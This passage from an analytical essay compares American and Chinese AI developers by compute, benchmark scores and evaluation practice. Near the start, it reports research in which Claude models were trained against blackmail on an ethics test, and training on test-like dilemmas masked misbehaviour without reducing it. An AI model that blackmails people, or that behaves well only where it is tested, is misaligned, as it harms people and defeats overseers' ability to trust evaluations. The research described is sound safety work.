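| Conversations in which a person asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

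The last two methods look equally good on this test alone, but their results differed in a separate, broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while training on the advice conversations gave the best result of the models compared, with one twenty-eighth of the material. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

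Anthropic had already used such dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had switched to the broader methods. Without the second audit, the company might have concluded that it had solved the problem with Sonnet 4.5.

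The quality of the examples mattered as much as their subject. Before training, Claude rewrote the answers in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no training. They compared these variants through many fine-tuning runs, without training a new model from scratch, so a developer with a modest budget could do similar work. The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work on larger ones.

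### Which failures become public

A developer can publish only the failures it has noticed, and it chooses which of those to describe. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their 2025 accounts after the faults had reached users, when saying nothing would have been awkward. Anthropic said it does not normally share so much technical detail. It also denied ever lowering Claude's quality because of high demand, a denial that a company short of chips has good reason to make. A developer that rejects a good model because of a broken test gets no customer complaints, so the public record probably leaves out some of the most expensive mistakes.

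Counting published failures would be a poor way to compare developers, because it takes skill and good tools to trace an intermittent compiler bug or discover that a trusted benchmark rejects correct answers. A company with weaker evaluation might have put complaints about the same problems down to chance and published nothing. Publishing failures could be a sign of a mature evaluation pipeline, but it could also reflect a company's culture or how much press attention it gets.

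It is even harder to tell from these cases how much evaluation affects who leads. OpenAI's bad update lasted days and Anthropic's faults lasted weeks, and neither company disclosed any lost business. Llama 4 did more lasting damage, but Meta had changed several things at once. Llama 4 was its first mixture-of-experts family, the post-training steps followed a new sequence, and one of those steps used less than half of the old examples. Any of these changes could have weakened the model, and accurate reporting would not have improved it.

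Anthropic's routing fault comes closest to a natural experiment. For a few weeks, Anthropic's servers gave some customers worse answers than others, largely by accident. The company could compare how many customers in each group stayed and how much they spent, after adjusting for how heavily each used Claude. That comparison would estimate the financial effect of a temporary drop in quality, but not the value of good tests when a developer is choosing among hundreds of possible changes to its next model.

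## How developers with more and less compute have fared

Outsiders can't inspect a company's internal tests, but they can estimate how many chips it has and measure how well its models perform. If compute determines which companies lead, those with more chips should generally have better-performing models.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The scores in the table come from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. The index combines nine tests and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally.

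| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Best model | Score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less |

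Anthropic's score comes from Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's score is GPT-6 Astra's 57 plus the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Wonder's 44 is Artificial Analysis's figure from November. Neither Grok 4.7 nor Muse Wonder Full, another version of Meta's model, can have scored above 50 in October, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's model, in sixth, scored 50.

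The chip estimates are about eleven months older than the scores. Some gap is reasonable because a model released in November depends on months of earlier experiments and training. But OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so the December estimates are a poor guide to what each company had by the autumn. The scores closest in date to those estimates are from January, when The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* gave GPT-5.2 50 points, Claude Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. The three developers with the most compute had the three highest-scoring models, within two points of each other.

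The ranges also overlap a great deal, and those for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all include every figure between 1.25 and 1.64 million. Some rankings are still more likely than others. If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 38% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, an 8% chance that Anthropic had more than OpenAI, and a 32% chance that Meta had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

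The estimates also differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centres draw. Anthropic's figure starts from a guess in OpenAI's memo to investors, though Epoch AI checked it against a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. That campus alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-known data centres. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of each company's much larger fleet its AI laboratory could use.

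### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI in compute before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which was 54% of OpenAI's total, and that it had 68% a year later.

The two companies then competed for first place for most of 2026, as the table shows. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times, so scores from different rows are not comparable, except in the last three rows, which all use version 5.

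| Date in 2026 | Highest score | Best score from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 |
| 24 July | Anthropic, 61 | OpenAI, 59 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, 66 | OpenAI and SpaceXAI, 61 |
| Later in September | Anthropic and OpenAI, 53 | Meta, 48 |
| 27 October | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 |
| November | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, about 62 |

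Comparing scores from different versions of the index would be misleading, because the same model's score can change when the tests do. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it took first place, about five points ahead of OpenAI's best model, as The Decoder reported. It scored 60 on the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) used on 24 July, 62 on the one that Artificial Analysis (2026) used on 1 September, and 50 on Artificial Analysis's version 4.3 later that month.

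Anthropic almost certainly still had less compute than OpenAI when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic spent about $8.6 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion over the year. Even if only 40% of OpenAI's spending came in the first half, it would have spent more than twice as much as Anthropic.

Most of Anthropic's largest compute deals followed its success with customers. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and began renting from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. By late May it had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the size of Anthropic's fleet five months earlier. In this case, good models brought in the money for more chips,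 the reverse of what a simple ranking by compute would suggest.

Supporters of the compute view can point out that Anthropic had plenty of chips by most companies' standards. It also used a larger share of its chips for research than OpenAI did, so OpenAI had only about 22% more research compute. That difference could easily have mattered less than a good decision about what to work on.

Anthropic's focus is the most plausible rival explanation. OpenAI serves around a billion people, while Anthropic concentrated early on coding and business customers. Epoch AI agrees with a ranking by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that puts Anthropic first among suppliers of AI to businesses, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Companies that use a model for work can show its developer where it fails on long tasks, which the index weights heavily. Anthropic also planned to use AI to speed up its research. Mowshowitz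 interprets its prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Better internal evaluation could also explain Anthropic's results. But Anthropic's tests missed three faults for weeks in 2025, and customers disliked several of its 2026 releases, including Claude Opus 5, which ranked first on the index in July. Both facts concern what happened after training, so they don't show whether Anthropic's tests for choosing training recipes were better than OpenAI's.

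### How the choice of test changes the leader

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends partly on how much is spent on each task. Artificial Analysis runs the leading models at their highest effort settings, which let them work for longer. Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task and cost $26.54. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting but only 35 at its lowest, which cost $0.98 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Anthropic held first place, but OpenAI was far ahead at about a dollar per task.

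Such efficiency lets OpenAI provide more service with the same chips. However, these costs are the prices customers pay, so they only roughly indicate how much compute was used.

Other tests rank the models differently even at high effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's lead came from mathematics, while Anthropic led in software engineering by 167 to 164. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They found the model weak at software engineering and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

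Which company's model comes out ahead depends on the tests, so any lead is small at most. The two companies are best described as close in late 2026, each with the better model for some work. This counts against the expectation that OpenAI's larger compute fleet would put it clearly ahead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

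### Google's many uses for its chips

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.42 million were running, because new chips take months to install. DeepMind took perhaps 35% of the half that went to Google's cloud business and perhaps 57% of the other half, so its share of the whole was:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

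That gives DeepMind about 1.58 million. The two shares are educated guesses, and DeepMind's real share could be from a third to two thirds.

DeepMind may have had more compute for research than OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, while DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. But Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's markup, so each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used about one million H100-equivalents for research alone.

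Yet Google was third in January and again in late November. In between, it took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, one day after version 5 of the index came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model had the best score on four of the nine tests, including ones on factual knowledge and scientific research, but not on the coding tests. Google had done poorly with coding agents until then, but Carbon came within three points of the leader on a separate coding index. Three weeks later, Google released Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

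One explanation, held by those who complained about queues and sales to rivals, is that Google's management gave researchers too few chips. Another is that Google put less effort into coding while Anthropic and OpenAI were building products for programmers, which may also have given them better data about where models fail. The quick improvement in autumn suggests that Google could correct much of this once it tried. That would be hard without a large fleet, so Google's record fits the idea that compute lets a company recover from a slow start, even if it doesn't prevent one.

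### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Like Google, it needs many of them for other work, mainly choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory has about half of the company's working chips (between a third and four fifths), plus a small amount of rented capacity.

Even the low end of that range would give Meta about as many chips as SpaceXAI. Meta had already trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, using about twice GPT-4's training compute, and by late 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for Llama 4. Llama 4's release was disappointing, which led Meta to start again with a new laboratory. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. It also recruited researchers from its rivals.

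The new laboratory's models have been uneven. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3 of the index, five points behind the leaders and one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 5, Muse Wonder was 21 points behind Fable 5.2. Chips can't explain a gap that large. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated on the MMLU-Pro exam, going from 44% to 65% takes about 12 times the training compute:

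[ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.44/0.56)] ÷ 0.789 = 1.09, and 10^1.09 ≈ 12

Anthropic's fleet was about 1.2 times the size of Meta's, or 2.8 times if Anthropic's true figure was at the top of its range and Meta's was at the bottom. The calculation is rough because the index combines several kinds of test and Meta may have used a smaller share of its fleet on this model than Anthropic used on its own.

The two versions of the index may give different results partly because they measure different things. Version 5 takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, the first time such tests have made up a majority. A developer whose internal evaluation relied too much on public benchmarks would lose ground on them. But version 5 also has more science and harder coding, so Meta could have lost ground without having relied too much on public benchmarks. Muse Wonder Full had the best score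 of any model on one of the nine tests, which has questions about long professional documents.

Management and time are at least as good an explanation of Meta's record as evaluation quality. Meta replaced most of the leadership of its AI work in 2025, and a new team needs time to build its data, software and tests. The record so far is good evidence that a company can't quickly take the lead by buying chips and paying high salaries, but weaker evidence about what the same team will do with the same chips in two years.

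SpaceXAI, by contrast, had the smallest fleet of the five, with about a third of OpenAI's compute in December 2025. But it built its data centres unusually fast and concentrated its chips on a few large runs, such as Grok 4's. It had apparently caught up by August 2026, when Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) notes that this was 23 points above Grok 4.3's score, and that the model cost only $0.84 per task.

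Harder tests soon showed that it had not caught up in everything. On version 2.1 of the command-line test Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%, in line with the leaders. Version 4.0 has jobs that take hours. There Grok 4.6 scored 20.3%, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for Fable 5.1, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). The easier version could no longer tell the models apart. (SpaceXAI ran its own model at a lower effort setting than its rivals', which accounts for some of the difference.)

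SpaceXAI responded with both compute and better-chosen tasks, giving Grok 4.7 a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning with more problems that take many hours. The new model scored 38.0% on the same test. Because SpaceXAI made these changes together, nobody outside the company can tell which helped most.

SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. Its managers may think the rent is worth more than what SpaceXAI's researchers would do with the chips. The rent could also help pay for the next data centre, since the company was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Either way, having spare chips did not give SpaceXAI the lead, and a company with a reliable way to turn chips into better models would be unlikely to rent them to its rivals.

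### Chinese developers and export controls

US export controls have restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy since October 2022. Nvidia could still sell them the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the US banned that too in October 2023. The US has changed the rules several times since. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its 2024 technical report, and much of the engineering the report describes was meant to keep the chips busy despite the slow connections.

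Leaders of Chinese laboratories have described the shortage of compute as a serious limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that meeting customers' demand took most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. Both had reason to stress the shortage, because it makes their results look more impressive, but their complaint is consistent with where they directed their effort.

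Much less is known about how much compute Chinese developers have. Epoch AI's estimates cover only American developers. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which would have been about an eighth of OpenAI's compute at the time. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so even a good count of the chips they own would miss some of what they use.

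The best Chinese models came close to the leaders on the older tests. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 when the leader had 61. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind on version 4.3 of the tests. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, with Kimi at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and it grew to 19 when Fable 5.2 came out. Most of the sudden widening came from changing the tests, since the three-point and 12-point gaps compare models from the same few weeks.

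| Test in version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line jobs) | 67% | 64% |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 45% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 34% | 63% |

The pattern across tests partly supports the compute view. Kimi scored highest of any model on one demanding test of agent work, which depends heavily on training after the main run. It was furthest behind on expert questions and scientific research. Half of the expert questions test knowledge, which depends more on the main training run. Distillation could produce the same pattern, since it helps most with the later stages of training. Tuning to public tests could also produce it, since the physics questions are private.

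These companies face export controls, but they also have much less money than the leaders. MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute was about 3% of OpenAI's, which would have left it far behind even without the controls. A better test would compare companies with equal budgets inside and outside China. Alibaba comes closest, because it could afford many more chips than the controls let it buy, but its best models have not done better than Moonshot's.

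The comparison with Meta is harder to explain by compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points more than Muse Wonder, although Meta could buy any chip it wanted and Moonshot could not. Muse Wonder Full may be slightly ahead of both. Moonshot seems to have got much more out of its compute than Meta did, through some mixture of ideas, good selection and help from other companies' models.

### A small developer with its own test

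Cursor, which sells a code editor, comes closest to competing through evaluation. It has trained a Composer model for programming from another company's base model, and it judges coding models with its own benchmark, CursorBench. A small company can do this because it skips the most expensive stage of training and only has to measure one kind of work, which it sees its customers doing every day.

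The benchmark has influence beyond Cursor. SpaceXAI used CursorBench 4.0 for the main chart in its announcement of Grok 4.7, evidently expecting customers to care about the result. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Fable 5.1. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has had similar success with FrontierCode, which tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's work. FrontierCode counts for 15% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

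This is good evidence that a company can write a respected test without much compute. It is weaker evidence that the test makes the company's own model competitive. Cursor has a strong incentive to adopt changes that raise its CursorBench score, so only tests by outsiders can show how far the improvement carries over. The base model also cost money, even if someone else paid for it. At the prices used earlier, a main training run the size of Kimi K2.5's costs about $13 million. A successful software company could afford that, but the figure excludes all the experiments that led up to the run.

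A specialist like Cursor also depends on other developers for its base model. If the best base models stay closed, Cursor has to start from a weaker one and hope that better training in one field makes up the difference.

### What five developers can show

The five cases are enough to disprove a strict rule that compute determines a developer's position. Anthropic led for much of 2026 without having the most compute, and Meta did not stay near the front despite having a large amount of it.

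They are too few to measure how strong the relationship is. Suppose Meta's best model ranks fourth and SpaceXAI's fifth. Anthropic is then two places higher by score than by compute, while OpenAI and Google are each one place lower. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated, is:

1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 2²) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7

Five companies in random order would match the compute ranking at least this well 12% of the time. If SpaceXAI ranks above Meta, the correlation falls to 0.6. On an index that put OpenAI first and Anthropic second, it would be 0.9, which a random order would reach only 4% of the time. A difference of one or two points between two companies therefore changes the evidence from weak to fairly good.

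The choice of companies also hides part of compute's effect. Epoch AI picked these five because it believes they have the most compute, and the largest fleet is less than three times the smallest. Many other companies have only a tiny fraction as many chips, but every developer that led the index at some point in 2026 was among the top three in compute. That fits the idea that a developer needs a great deal of compute to compete at all, and that other factors decide the order among those that have it.

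These other factors are difficult to separate. An equation with a constant and four explanatory variables, such as compute, evaluation, focus and management, can fit five scores perfectly even if all four variables are irrelevant. Observers can also easily judge management or talent by the results and then use that judgment to explain the same results. For example, they would have considered Meta's hiring a great success if Muse Wonder had come first.

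Following the same companies over time would help more than ranking them once. The Colossus 1 deal offers an unusually clear case because it moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about half of SpaceXAI's December 2025 fleet, from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Within three months of the deal becoming public, Grok 4.6 had caught up with OpenAI's best model, although Grok should have fallen behind if a developer's results closely followed its compute. However, SpaceXAI was adding chips at Colossus 2 in the same months, and it may have agreed to the deal because it could spare the older ones. Outsiders would need to know how many chips SpaceXAI's researchers had each month to tell whether the loss mattered, and neither company publishes that.
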